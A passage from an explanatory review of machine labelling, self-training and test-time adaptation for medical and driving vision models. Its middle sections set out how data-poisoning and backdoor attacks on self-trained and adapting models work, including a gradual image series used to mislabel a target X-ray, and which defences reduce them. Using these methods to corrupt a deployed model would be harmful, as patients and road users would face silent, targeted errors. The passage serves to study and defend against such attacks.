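Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether existing plans would respond to drift. The review of radiology devices found no mention in the public summaries of continuous performance monitoring or predefined drift triggers for retraining. Manufacturers may have given the FDA these details privately, but the hospitals that use the devices cannot check them.

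### Attackers who stay within the limits

An attacker may be able to do harm without breaking any of the limits, because a version with a backdoor could meet every acceptance criterion and go into service automatically. Publishing details of the tests may make this easier. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the test methods and the performance that an update must achieve. This information helps doctors, but it also shows an attacker how much damage would go unnoticed.

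Defenders of automatic updates reasonably reply that limits can apply to the data as well as to performance. The FDA asks what controls will prevent the "malicious addition or deletion of data". The hospital group could reject images from unlisted sources and cap each hospital's share of new images. These rules would stop many outsiders, but they would be less effective against an employee with access rights to the archive or an attacker who had broken into a listed hospital's systems.

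Supporters of automatic updates can also point out that a human approver who sees only the test scores would approve the poisoned version too. Poisoning is therefore an argument against automatic release only if reviewers notice things that the automatic checks miss.

Rollback limits how long a bad version can do harm, but only after somebody notices the harm. Restoring the old model leaves the poisoned images in the training pool, so the next update could train on them again. The plan would have to stop automatic retraining until staff had traced and removed those images.

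Advance limits work better for recalibration than for retraining, because reviewers can work out beforehand what each permitted setting would do on existing test images, but they cannot preview a retrained model in the same way. In the London mammography trial, staff raised the threshold themselves to reduce excess alarms. A plan could let software make that adjustment within a stated range. Alarms may also rise because more patients are ill, and software that raised the threshold in response would suppress true alarms. But people can foresee that danger and write a rule for it, such as requiring fresh labels before any change.

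## The case for machine labelling and self-training

Automatic updates need labelled images as much as manual ones do, and radiologists take far longer to label 5,000 X-rays than to approve one update. In *STELLAR* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues, most of whom work at the driverless-car company Waymo, call manual annotation "a major bottleneck for data scaling". Their driving dataset contains 431 billion boxes around objects. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) estimates that a person needs about seven seconds to draw a flat box, which is simpler than Waymo's three-dimensional ones. At that speed, more than 400,000 people would have to draw boxes full time for a year. Tools that carry a box from one frame to the next would shorten the work, but even a hundredfold saving would leave over 4,000 person-years. A company that insisted on human labels would have to leave most of its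 recordings unused.

Supporters of machine labelling therefore want people to label a small share of the data carefully and leave the rest to software. Their best evidence comes from driving systems and Meta's image-outlining models, because the developers have measured how useful the machine labels are.

### How self-training works

Self-training means training a model on pseudo-labels produced by the model itself or an earlier version of it. The hypothetical hospital group would start by training a model, the teacher, on the 5,000 X-rays that radiologists have labelled. The teacher then labels the other 95,000. Software keeps the labels that reach a confidence threshold, say 0.95, and sets the other images aside. A second model, the student, trains on the radiologists' labels and the pseudo-labels that were kept. If the student does well, it becomes the next teacher and labels the 95,000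 images again, and the cycle repeats.

Training makes the student's loss, a measure of its total error, as small as possible. A common form of the loss adds the error on human labels to the error on pseudo-labels:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ (1/M) Σⱼ mⱼ ℓ(f(uⱼ), ŷⱼ)

Here xᵢ is one of the N images with a human label yᵢ, and uⱼ is one of the M images without one. The student is f, and ŷⱼ is the pseudo-label the teacher assigns to uⱼ. The loss ℓ measures the gap between the student's output and the label. mⱼ is 1 if the teacher's confidence reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, so low-confidence pseudo-labels add nothing. λ sets how much the pseudo-labels count overall. With λ at 1, each of the hospital group's human labels counts 19 times as much as a pseudo-label, because the first average runs over 5,000 images and the second over 95,000.

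A student model can learn from a teacher model's guesses partly because developers often distort the student's copy of an image, for example by blurring or cropping it. The student then has to match the answer the teacher gave on the clean image. The teacher's random mistakes also partly cancel out over thousands of images, but its systematic mistakes do not and can pass to the next teacher.

A high threshold lets through fewer wrong labels but also fewer labels overall, and it is hard to set for rare diseases. Suppose 3% of patients have a collapsed lung and, as an extreme case, an uninformative teacher model gives every patient a 3% risk. The model would be well calibrated, and 97% confident that each patient did not have the condition. All 95,000 images would pass a threshold of 0.95, and about 2,850 collapsed lungs would enter the training data with the wrong label. A stricter threshold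 for "no collapsed lung" would prevent this, but someone has to know about the problem to set one.

*YawDD+* (2025), a dataset for detecting drowsy drivers, used a confidence threshold to decide which labels people should check. A model labelled yawns in cropped images of drivers' mouths. Labels with confidence above 95% were kept, and people checked the other images in batches of 64. About 80% of the automatic labels were correct. The images that needed a person included those with extreme lighting or ambiguous mouth positions, so human effort went where it was most useful.

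### Labelling a drive after it is over

A car has to act on what its sensors have shown so far, but a labelling program works on the finished recording and can also use what happened next. Suppose a van disappears behind a parked bus. The car has to guess where the van is, but in the recording the van comes out on the other side two seconds later, and the program can work backwards to fill in the hidden part of its path. The program can also be larger and slower than one that has to run in a car.

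Waymo's auto-labeller uses past and future frames in this way. The company trained it on human-labelled recordings, then used it to label the rest of a collection of more than 50 million ten-second segments. Li and colleagues trained their new perception model in three stages. It learned first from machine labels with a confidence score of at least 0.3, then from 600,000 human-annotated segments, and finally from 798 segments of the public Waymo Open Dataset. On that dataset's detection test, one version of the model scored 66.8 out of 100 with the last stage alone, 71.5 with the machine-labelled stage added, and 75.7 with all three.

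The machine labels therefore added 4.7 points and the extra human labels another 4.2, even though there were more than 80 machine-labelled segments for every human-labelled one. Because the stages came in a fixed order, these figures don't measure the exact value of each kind of label, but the human labels were clearly useful. Each increase in machine-labelled data helped less than the one before, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the quality of the labels and partly to how repetitive driving is.

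The value of seeing later frames is clearest in work from the chipmaker Qualcomm. In *MotionSync*, Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues (2026) trained the same detector on different mixtures of human and machine labels for Waymo recordings. The last column compares each score with that of a detector trained only on human labels.

| Human labels | Labels for the remaining recordings | Share of the full score |
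|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 79.5% |
| 10% | Machine labels from past frames only | 87.7% |
| 10% | Machine labels revised with later frames | 92.6% |
| 25% | Machine labels revised with later frames | 96.9% |
| 50% | Machine labels revised with later frames | 98.8% |

They conclude that the quality of the pseudo-labels, not the labelling budget, had limited the detector. They emphasise the 25% result, but they didn't report a run with 25% human labels and no machine labels, so the contribution of the machine labels is only clear at 10%.

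In a second experiment, Ahuja and colleagues retrained parts of their tracking program, which follows objects from frame to frame, on its own output. When that output had been corrected using later frames, which were not available to the program when it produced the output, the program gained 73% as much as it did from human labels. When it trained on the uncorrected output, it did worse than with no retraining.

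In hospitals, follow-up scans can serve the same purpose as later frames. A CT scan taken an hour after an X-ray may show whether the lung had collapsed, and software could use that finding to label the X-ray. The label would have stronger evidence behind it than a model's prediction from the same X-ray, but only X-rays of patients who needed a CT scan could be labelled this way.

Whether machine labels are as good as human ones depends partly on how researchers compare them. In *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), three experienced labellers relabelled five Waymo recordings, and the machine's vehicle labels scored about one point below their average. *DetZero* (2023) reports machine labels that beat the human average, but the people in that comparison labelled single frames, while the reference labels drew on several, so the machine had more information than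 they did. DetZero's labels also included fewer pedestrians than the human labels did, particularly at a distance.

Software can also supply information that a labeller lacks. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) describes a model that recognises a car's make, model and generation from camera images and infers its dimensions. For partly hidden cars, the inferred dimensions could be more accurate than the initial human labels. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) uses drone images to label objects that ground sensors capture only in part. Detectors trained on those labels performed about as well as detectors trained on human labels when the test required only moderate overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Moderate overlap may be enough to detect a cyclist, but not to judge how much room to leave.

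### The Segment Anything data engines

Meta's Segment Anything models (SAM) outline objects in images. Each version came with a "data engine", in which the model proposes outlines, people or other models check them, and the model trains on the results. This is close to self-training, but adds a check before the outlines are used for training.

In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) built the most elaborate data engine. The SAM 3 model takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines everything in the image that fits. In the engine, one model suggests phrases and another draws the outlines (masks). A first check accepts or rejects each mask, and a second tests whether any matching object is missing. People then correct the images that fail the second check.

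In the first phase, people did all the checking and produced 4.3 million pairs of an image and a phrase. Carion and colleagues used those decisions to train versions of Meta's language model Llama, called "AI verifiers", to carry out the same two checks. The next two phases relied increasingly on the verifiers and added about 142 million pairs, while the team retrained SAM 3 thirteen times. About 97% of the pairs come from phases in which software did some of the checking, though people still corrected difficult cases. In the fourth phase, which covered video, people verified everything. A separate dataset of 1.4 billion masks involved no human labelling or checking.

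The team tested the verifiers against the majority vote of several people. The verifiers agreed with the majority on mask quality 77.7% of the time, compared with 75% for a single human checker. On missing objects, they agreed 81.1% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the human. The verifiers roughly matched a human checker, but both disagreed with the majority in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. Some disagreement is unavoidable because many phrases are ambiguous. For example, "mirror" may or may not include the frame.

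AI verifiers sped up labelling most when a phrase matched nothing in the image. On images of food and drink, a new subject for the system, people working from scratch took an average of 90 seconds per image-phrase pair. People using the data engine without AI verifiers took 50 seconds, and with the verifiers the human time fell to 23. For phrases that matched nothing, the verifiers cut the time from 30 seconds to six, but for phrases that matched something, they cut it only from 207 seconds to 152. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) describes the gain for phrases with no match as "approximately 5x faster than humans", but the people in that comparison were already working with machine-drawn masks.

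Labels that no person had checked improved the model, but less than corrected labels did. In a set of shorter training runs, a model trained on existing public datasets scored 23.7 on Meta's main test. Adding the fully automatic dataset raised the score to 32.8, adding the corrected dataset instead raised it to 45.5, and adding both raised it to 47.4. The corrected dataset also covered a wider range of images, which probably explains part of its advantage.

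The food and drink images provide the best evidence for leaving people out of labelling. Carion and colleagues excluded food and drink from the training of SAM 3 and its AI verifiers, then had the system label those images without human help. Raw machine labels improved the model only a little. Labels that had passed the AI verifiers eventually worked about as well as labels that people had checked and corrected, and the student model outperformed the system that had labelled its training data. These results depended on high-quality general material making up half the training data. Without it, all the results were worse and the human labels had a larger lead.

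Earlier versions of SAM also moved from manual to automatic labelling. In *Segment Anything* (2023), annotators first drew masks with the model's help, then added only those it had missed. A fully automatic stage then produced 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images. The earlier stages had produced 10.2 million masks, less than 1% of the final number, according to *From SAM to SAM 2* (2024). *SAM 2* (2024) reports that the model's help cut the time to label a video frame from 37.8 seconds to 4.5, with comparable quality. But on video, SAM 3 annotators who started from machine proposals took 40% longer than those who started from nothing, though they also found 9% more objects.

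### Adapting to the images at hand

In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts to the images it is processing. The method aims to recover accuracy lost to drift without waiting for labels or needing the original training data.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) explains a widely used method called TENT. Many vision models have normalisation layers that rescale signals using averages from the training images. If a new scanner produces brighter X-rays, those averages no longer fit, so TENT recalculates them from each incoming batch. It then adjusts a small number of scaling parameters to make the model's answers more decisive. It measures indecision by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives each possible answer. Entropy is 0.69 for a 50–50 answer and 0.20 for a 95–5 answer. The method assumes that a decisive answer is more likely to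 be right, which is reasonable for a model that was accurate to begin with.

*Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) compares several adaptation methods on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to descriptions, using four image collections that differ from the standard ImageNet photographs. Without adaptation, CLIP was right 57.2% of the time on average. TPT, which adjusts the model's text prompt separately for each image, raised this to 60.8%, removing about one error in 12. The gain was seven percentage points on photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, and less than two on sketches. None of the collections contains medical scans or road scenes, so the result shows that adaptation without labels can work, but not how much a hospital or a car maker would gain.

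### Cost, consistency, rare events and speed

Estimates of the savings vary enormously. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* estimates that automatic labelling takes about 1/5,000 of the time of human labelling and costs 1/100,000 as much as a commercial labelling service. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites a 33–36% reduction in manual effort when a model drafts the outlines. The figures differ mainly because the first assumes that machines replace people altogether, while in the second people still do most of the work, so most of the possible saving depends on not checking the labels.

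How long checking takes compared with labelling by hand also depends on the task. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a collection of street obstacle images that SAM 3 labelled and people verified, points out that drawing boxes takes longer the more objects an image contains, while reviewing them takes about the same time however many there are. Machine drafts therefore save the most time on crowded images, such as a photo of a row of traffic cones. The hospital group would save much less, because a radiologist checking a yes-or-no label for a collapsed lung still has to read the X-ray, which is most of the work of labelling it.

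A fixed program always draws the same outline on the same image, whereas people's outlines vary from person to person and from day to day. Pasquetti, Pasqui and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in 3D Aortic CTA Segmentation for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Management*, review software that outlines the body's main artery on CT scans so that surgeons can choose the right size of implant. They find that it can make measurements faster and more reproducible than manual outlining, but they still consider expert supervision essential. A program can still repeat the same error, but a repeated error is easier to correct once somebody has found it.

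Rare events are a good reason to use unlabelled images. The hospital group's labelled X-rays include only about 150 collapsed lungs, while its 95,000 unlabelled ones include about 2,850. If a teacher confidently found even 60% of those, the student would have over 12 times as many examples to learn from. The added examples would mostly be obvious cases, however, because faint ones are less likely to pass the threshold. *CARD* (2026) describes a dataset of potholes and speed bumps for which people looked through every frame to find the hazards before a model helped to label them.

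Human labelling's greatest weakness is its speed. *ROD-Dataset* reports that with SAM 3 as the labeller, adding a new type of object takes "one prompt change and one re-run, not a new annotation campaign". A new prompt works only if the labelling model already recognises the object. Test-time adaptation is faster still because nobody has to look at the images first, but the lack of review also helps anyone who has tampered with them.

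### The work that people still do

Few of these systems are trained entirely without human help. People usually supply the first labels, write the rules and label the test set, even when software does nearly everything in between.

| System | First labels | Rules and corrections | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 (Carion and colleagues) | 4.3 million image-phrase pairs that people checked | Labelling guidelines, and corrections to images that fail a check | Labels from up to three people for each image and phrase |
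| Waymo's model (Li and colleagues) | The recordings used to train the auto-labeller | The 0.3 cut-off, and 600,000 human-annotated segments for the second stage | Waymo Open Dataset |
| Qualcomm's system (Ahuja and colleagues) | 10–50% of recordings, plus detailed labels for a program that checks the results | Limits on how fast each type of object can plausibly accelerate | Human labels on separate recordings |
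| Road hazards (*CARD*) | 40% of the frames that show a hazard | Definitions of what counts as a pothole or speed bump | A tenth of the hand-labelled frames |

Other recent driving projects also keep people involved throughout. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), software labels what rules and models can handle reliably, and people review complex or ambiguous cases. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) describes a project in which people verify machine labels for traffic signs but draw lane maps themselves, because reliable automatic map labelling "remains an open problem".

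The amount of human work also depends on how familiar the images are to the labelling model. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 does poorly on specialised subjects it has not trained on, such as aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images. Hospitals, aviation and armed forces would therefore benefit less from it at first than a project that labels everyday objects such as traffic cones. The model adapts quickly after training on a small number of human labels from the new field, but in these fields experts have to make those labels.

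## Does self-training make data poisoning easier?

Machine labelling saves money because nobody looks at most of the images, but this also makes it easier for an attacker to slip in poisoned ones. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) was the first study of this risk. Semi-supervised learning means training on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and the leading methods Carlini tested all rely on self-training.

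Experiments since then suggest that self-training makes poisoning easier, mainly because more people can tamper with the data. Whether the learning method is also more vulnerable depends on the attack.

### Why unlabelled images are a target

Developers rarely examine unlabelled images closely, and some copy them from the internet, where anyone can post a picture. Because the model trains on its own guesses, an attacker can poison it by influencing those guesses, without access to the labelling process. People could review every unlabelled image, but Carlini points out that a team willing to pay for that might as well label them all.

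However, glancing at an image costs less than labelling it. Carlini notes that a person with no medical training can discard pictures that obviously aren't medical scans. This would stop crude tampering but might not stop more careful attempts. When Carlini used more natural-looking images and poisoned 1% of the pool, the attack still worked in nine out of ten trials.

### How a wrong label spreads

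Self-training relies on similar images usually having the same label. The hypothetical hospital group's model would first become confident about unlabelled X-rays that closely resemble the 5,000 the radiologists labelled, and then about X-rays that resemble those. This is how correct labels spread through the pool.

A wrong label can spread in the same way. Suppose an attacker wants the model to label a particular X-ray normal although it shows a collapsed lung. Adding only that X-ray to the pool would probably achieve nothing, because the model would label it correctly. But if the attacker also adds a series of images that change gradually from a healthy X-ray into the target, the model may carry the label "normal" from each image to the next, because neighbouring images are almost identical, until it mislabels the target.

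In one training run that Carlini recorded, the model recognised the genuine image at the start of the series after about ten passes through the data, and mislabelled the target after about 80. All the human labels were correct. A confidence threshold gives little protection, because the model becomes confident about each image in the series before moving on to the next.

### What Carlini's experiments found

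Carlini used three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN has about 604,000 images of house numbers. STL-10, which Carlini considered the most realistic, has 1,000 labelled images and 100,000 unlabelled ones. Most experiments used MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch, the three most accurate of seven learning methods. Carlini made eight attempts in each setting, choosing the target image and its wrong label at random. An attempt succeeded only if the finished model gave the target that label.

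Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled images succeeded in 67% of attempts, and poisoning 0.5% succeeded in 91%. The models' accuracy on other images stayed the same.

Carlini reports that comparable attacks on labelled data need to poison about 1% of it. That figure comes from earlier work, not a side-by-side test, so the tenfold difference is only a rough guide. Percentages can also mislead when the two sets differ in size. For the hospital group, 0.1% of the unlabelled pool is 95 images, while 1% of the labelled set is 50. If both percentages held there, which nobody has shown, an attacker would need more images to poison the unlabelled pool, but those images would be easier to insert unnoticed because no radiologist would look at them.

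More accurate learning methods were also more vulnerable. In a test on CIFAR-10, attacks on the three best methods succeeded more than 80% of the time, while attacks on four older methods, which were at most about 60% accurate, rarely worked. When Carlini deliberately trained the three best methods badly, attacks on them succeeded less often. This is probably because better methods learn more from unlabelled images, including the poisoned ones. If so, developers cannot expect progress in self-training to solve the problem. Carlini acknowledges that the attack may suit recent methods better because it was developed mostly on them, but thinks this unlikely because the attack is so simple.

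More human labels protected only some of the methods. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 cut successful attacks on MixMatch from five in eight to one in eight, but successful attacks on FixMatch stayed at seven in eight. These samples are small, and seven successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. Carlini made so few attempts because a single FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 took 20 hours on a graphics card.

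In a larger experiment with 1,600 shorter training runs, Carlini tested which images were most at risk. About half the attacks succeeded. Some target images were almost impossible to poison, while attacks on others succeeded nearly every time. Carlini could not explain the difference, so a defender cannot protect the most vulnerable images first.

In another test, which resembles the hospital group's quarterly updates, Carlini trained a model on half of the unlabelled data, then continued training it on the other half, 0.1% of which was poisoned. The attack succeeded in eight of ten trials. The attacker knew the existing model's parameters, which is realistic if a developer starts from a model that anyone can download.

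### Easier to reach or easier to fool?

Carlini's attack targets one chosen image. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, studied backdoors, which affect any image with the trigger. Their attacker knew the classes and the learning method but not the labelled images or the model's design. Poisoning 0.2% of the training data was usually enough to make the model misclassify more than 80% of the test images with the trigger.

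The same attack also worked on ordinary supervised learning, in which every training image has a label. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 88.1% of the time against FixMatch and 99.8% of the time against supervised learning, or 88.9% when the supervised training used the same kind of heavy image distortion as self-training. The learning method therefore made little difference to this attack's success rate. But self-training changed who could carry it out, because the attacker no longer had to get anything into the labelled set.

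Self-training can even block an attack. Another backdoor method that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested worked almost every time on supervised learning and almost never on self-training. *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web* (2023) describes one reason attacks can fail. If an attacker plants pictures of cats and wants the model to learn them as dogs, self-training tends to end up labelling them as cats, whereas in supervised learning a wrong label stays wrong unless somebody corrects it.

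The fairest comparison is in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022). They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and tested the same kinds of poisoned images against FixMatch and supervised learning. When the images were unaltered except for the trigger, the backdoor worked 73.7% of the time against FixMatch and 32.9% against supervised learning. With moderately altered images, the figures were 93.6% and 82.6%. Heavily altered images worked well against supervised learning but failed against FixMatch, which gave them many different pseudo-labels and so learned to ignore their shared trigger. Results varied widely between classes, and the comparison covers only this dataset.

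On this evidence, self-training is more vulnerable to poisoned images that look fairly normal and less vulnerable to images that are badly distorted or don't match their labels. Human reviewers are also most likely to notice the distorted and mislabelled images.

### Carlini's two defences

Both defences in Carlini's paper use software to pick out a small number of suspicious images, which people can then review or remove. Carlini did not conclude that people must inspect everything.

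One defence removes groups of unusually similar images. The attack uses a series of images that changes gradually from one picture into another, which forms such a group, and removing the largest group stopped the attack completely in Carlini's tests. However, the defence needs a good measure of similarity. Two images can look alike to a person and still differ greatly pixel by pixel, so Carlini expected attackers and defenders to keep outmanoeuvring each other.

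Carlini's other defence looks for abnormal behaviour during training. After each pass through the data, software records the model's prediction for every unlabelled image. The prediction for an ordinary image depends on many others, while the prediction for a poisoned image mostly follows those for a few other poisoned images, changing in the same way one pass later. Whenever the attack had worked, this difference perfectly separated poisoned images from clean ones. When the attack had failed, the defence still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. At that rate, the hospital group would have to check about 95 harmless X-rays, a manageable number.

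The defence roughly doubles the training time, because developers have to train the model once to find the poison and again without it. It could also raise false alarms on repeat scans of the same patient. The clean images that Carlini's software came closest to flagging were near-duplicates of one another, and hospitals may create similar near-duplicates by X-raying an intensive-care patient every day. A hospital would need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own archive.

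No other team appears to have published a test of either defence. Carlini expected future attacks to defeat the one that monitors training. The closest later evidence comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who tried an existing defence that looks for images the model learns suspiciously fast. It did not reduce the success rate of their backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, which was 88.1% without the defence and 89.3% with it. Carlini's method measures something else and was meant for a different attack, so it might do better, but a perfect score against one attack is weak evidence that a defence will stop another.

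### Defences against backdoors

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested five existing defences, and none was reliable. The best defence designed to repair the model cut the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 64%. Another, designed to detect triggers in the images a trained model receives, caught over 90% of triggers in one setting but failed in the other three.

Defences designed for self-training have done much better. Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, altered the fine detail in every unlabelled image before training, which broke up the trigger. The attack's success rate fell from 99.78% to 0%, with a slight loss of accuracy on clean images. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, combined a blurring filter with a more cautious way of learning from pseudo-labels, and reduced the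 average success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. Those two measures lowered accuracy on clean images, so the team also mixed labelled and unlabelled images to recover it.

Both defences rely on the trigger being a fine pattern repeated across the whole image, so they may fail against other triggers and would probably not stop Carlini's attack, which uses no trigger. In medical images, blurring could also remove diagnostic detail along with the trigger, because a collapsed lung may appear only as a thin, faint line.

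Wang and colleagues also assume that people have carefully inspected the labelled images. Their defence reduces the need to review the unlabelled pool, but it still depends on a small set of labels that the attacker has not touched.

### Tampering with a model that adapts in service

Test-time adaptation gives an attacker a more direct way to poison a model, because the model learns from the same images it makes predictions on. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) explains why one contributor's images can change another's results. The model adjusts itself to a whole batch before making predictions, so its prediction for any one image depends partly on the others, whereas a fixed model processes each image separately.

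Suppose several clinics send X-rays to the same service, which uses TENT. If someone doctors one clinic's images, the batch averages that TENT relies on shift for every clinic. TENT also adjusts some of the model's parameters, so the damage can carry over into later batches.

Early studies of this danger gave the attacker large advantages. Some assumed the attacker could see the model's parameters as they changed, see other users' images, or poison the model before adaptation began. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, removed these advantages. Their attacker knew the original model but afterwards saw only its answers to images the attacker had submitted.

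Under these conditions, many adaptation methods proved safer than earlier work had suggested, but simple ones were still highly vulnerable. On artificially degraded CIFAR-10 images, the most damaging attack raised TENT's error rate from 19.7% to 73.9%, well above the 43.8% of a model that had never adapted. CoTTA and ROID, which have more safeguards, started with error rates of about 16% and never exceeded 21%. On a harder dataset based on ImageNet, even TENT under attack was slightly more accurate than the unadapted model.

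Su and colleagues then added safeguards to the simple method one at a time. They used two attacks, one that pushes the model towards confident wrong answers and one that makes it unsure. Each row of the table includes the safeguards from the rows above.

| Safeguard added | Error when the attack causes confident mistakes | Error when the attack causes uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
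| Do not learn from images the model is unsure about | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Require consistent answers on altered copies of an image | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Learn from a slowly changing average of past versions | 20.2% | 19.8% |

With all three safeguards, the error rate fell almost to its level without an attack. Randomly resetting a few parameters to their original values also helped when used alone, but added nothing to the other three. These results come from one image collection, and a real attacker could design around the safeguards.

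Another approach is to make each batch's statistics harder to distort. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes an earlier method, MedBN, which uses medians instead of averages. If nine X-rays have a brightness of 100 and a doctored one has a brightness of 200, the average rises to 110 but the median stays at 100. The method works only while doctored images are a minority of the batch. A service could also adapt separately for each clinic, so that a clinic's images could harm only its own results.

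All these tests measured the error rate using true labels, which operators usually don't have. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) found that tampering can be hard to notice without true labels, because the overall pattern of predictions may still look normal.

### How far the laboratory results apply

None of these experiments used medical scans, road scenes or military images. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, and some of the models had just 40 human labels, compared with the hospital group's 5,000.

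The training process may matter even more. In the methods that Carlini attacked most successfully, the model keeps relabelling the pool while it trains, so a wrong label has many chances to spread. The hospital group's teacher model would finish training on the radiologists' labels before it labelled anything. A wrong label could then spread only when a student became the next teacher, which should slow the attack and might stop it. This would not hinder a backdoor, because the teacher could label every poisoned image correctly and the student could still learn to associate the trigger with that label.

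Critics can also object that Carlini's main attack requires the attacker to know at least one labelled training image, though that is easy when developers use public collections such as NIH-CXR14. Without that knowledge, about half the attempts succeeded when 1% of the pool was poisoned. For the hospital group, that would mean 950 images, which would be harder to insert if each contributor's share were capped. Even the failed attempts made the model misclassify the target, but not as the class the attacker had chosen. In a yes-or-no task such as finding collapsed lungs, there is only one wrong answer, so any misclassification would be the one the attacker wanted.

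A backdoor's trigger may also be hard to place in practice. The trigger in Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments covered the entire image. Someone with access to a hospital's files could add such a pattern, but creating one in front of a moving car would be much harder.

The evidence in these papers comes from experiments, not from attacks on working systems. A lack of known incidents is somewhat reassuring, since it may mean that attackers have easier options, such as putting a patch on a road sign. But it is weak evidence of safety, because a targeted attack affects only one case and the error looks like an ordinary mistake. A hospital would probably never find out unless somebody kept the training images and went back to examine them.

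### What would settle the question

A convincing test would use real scans or driving footage and give the attacker the same access in every case. Researchers would poison copies of one dataset with the same number of images, then compare three ways of training a model. In the first, people would label every image. In the second, a teacher model would label most of them without review. The third would add the best available defences to the second, and people would check the images those defences flagged. The attacker should know which defences are in use, because published defences rarely stay secret.

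The test would need far more than eight attempts per setting. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes about 80 training runs per method. At 20 hours a run, comparing two methods would take 3,200 hours on a graphics card. Large scans would cost more, but a car maker or a national health service could afford the test.

Companies could gather evidence from the field using image pools they already hold. They could run detection software on the images, trace the origin of any it flagged and publish how often they found tampering. To learn how much the software misses, they could secretly plant harmless test images in a copy of the pool and count how many it flagged.

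Supporters of machine labelling would have a good answer to Carlini if the defended system let through no more attacks than full human labelling. This could happen even if self-training remains easy to poison, because clean-label poisoning can also get past people who label every image.

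## How self-training goes wrong without an attacker

Pseudo-labels can damage a model even if nobody tampers with the data, because the model's ordinary mistakes can enter its next round of training. In confirmation bias, a model trains on its own confident mistakes. In a feedback loop, the model's output changes the data developers collect later, as when a radiologist's report follows the model's suggestion. In model collapse, rare cases disappear as developers repeatedly train models on material generated by earlier models.

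### Why most positive pseudo-labels can be wrong

Suppose the hypothetical hospital group's model labels 100,000 new X-rays, of which 2% show a collapsed lung. It finds 80% of the collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 5% of the other X-rays.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's label: collapsed lung | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Model's label: normal | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
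| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The labels are 94.7% accurate overall, but about three-quarters of the positive ones are wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for rare conditions, since a program that called every X-ray normal would be 98% accurate.

Wrong positives dominate because patients without a collapsed lung outnumber the others by 49 to one. Let p be the share of patients with the condition, s the share of them that the model finds, and f the share of other patients that it wrongly flags. The share of positive labels that are correct is then

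sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here the share of positive labels that are correct is 0.016 / 0.065, or about 25%. At the 0.4% rate of collapsed lung in PadChest, the Spanish collection, it would be 6%. For 95% of the positive labels to be correct at a rate of 2%, the model would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.09% of patients without a collapsed lung while still finding 80% of the collapsed lungs.

A student model that copied these labels exactly would flag 6.5% of patients. Many of the 4,900 false alarms would probably share a cause, such as skin folds, and the student could then learn to label skin folds as collapsed lungs.

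### What a confidence threshold can repair

A threshold removes mistakes that the model is unsure about. Suppose the group keeps positive labels only when the model's score is at least 0.95, and 1,000 correct labels and 50 wrong ones pass. Fewer than 5% of the remaining positive labels would be wrong.

The threshold does much less to correct the 400 missed cases. If the model has learned to look for chest drains, it may give a patient without a drain a score near zero, and software would keep the wrong label "normal" at any practical threshold. The group would also lose 600 correct positive labels, mostly for faint collapses, which are the most useful examples for training the student. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for photographs of the sky, where strict thresholds may select mostly easy examples that add little information.

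According to *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), FixMatch uses one fixed confidence threshold, whereas FlexMatch adapts it to each class and FreeMatch adjusts it automatically. A lower threshold for a rare class lets through more of its cases, but also more false alarms. *CoVar* (2026) argues that all these methods still rely mainly on the model's highest probability, so it also considers how the model spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. This cannot help with a yes-or-no question, because all the remaining probability goes to the one other class. According to *MTSSL* (2026), thresholds remain the usual remedy for confirmation bias because the alternatives need more computing.

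### How confidence in mistakes grows

Thresholds work only while confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and self-training can undermine this. If a skin fold scores 0.96 and is wrongly labelled positive, training on it raises the scores of similar skin folds, and some that failed the threshold at 0.90 pass in the next round.

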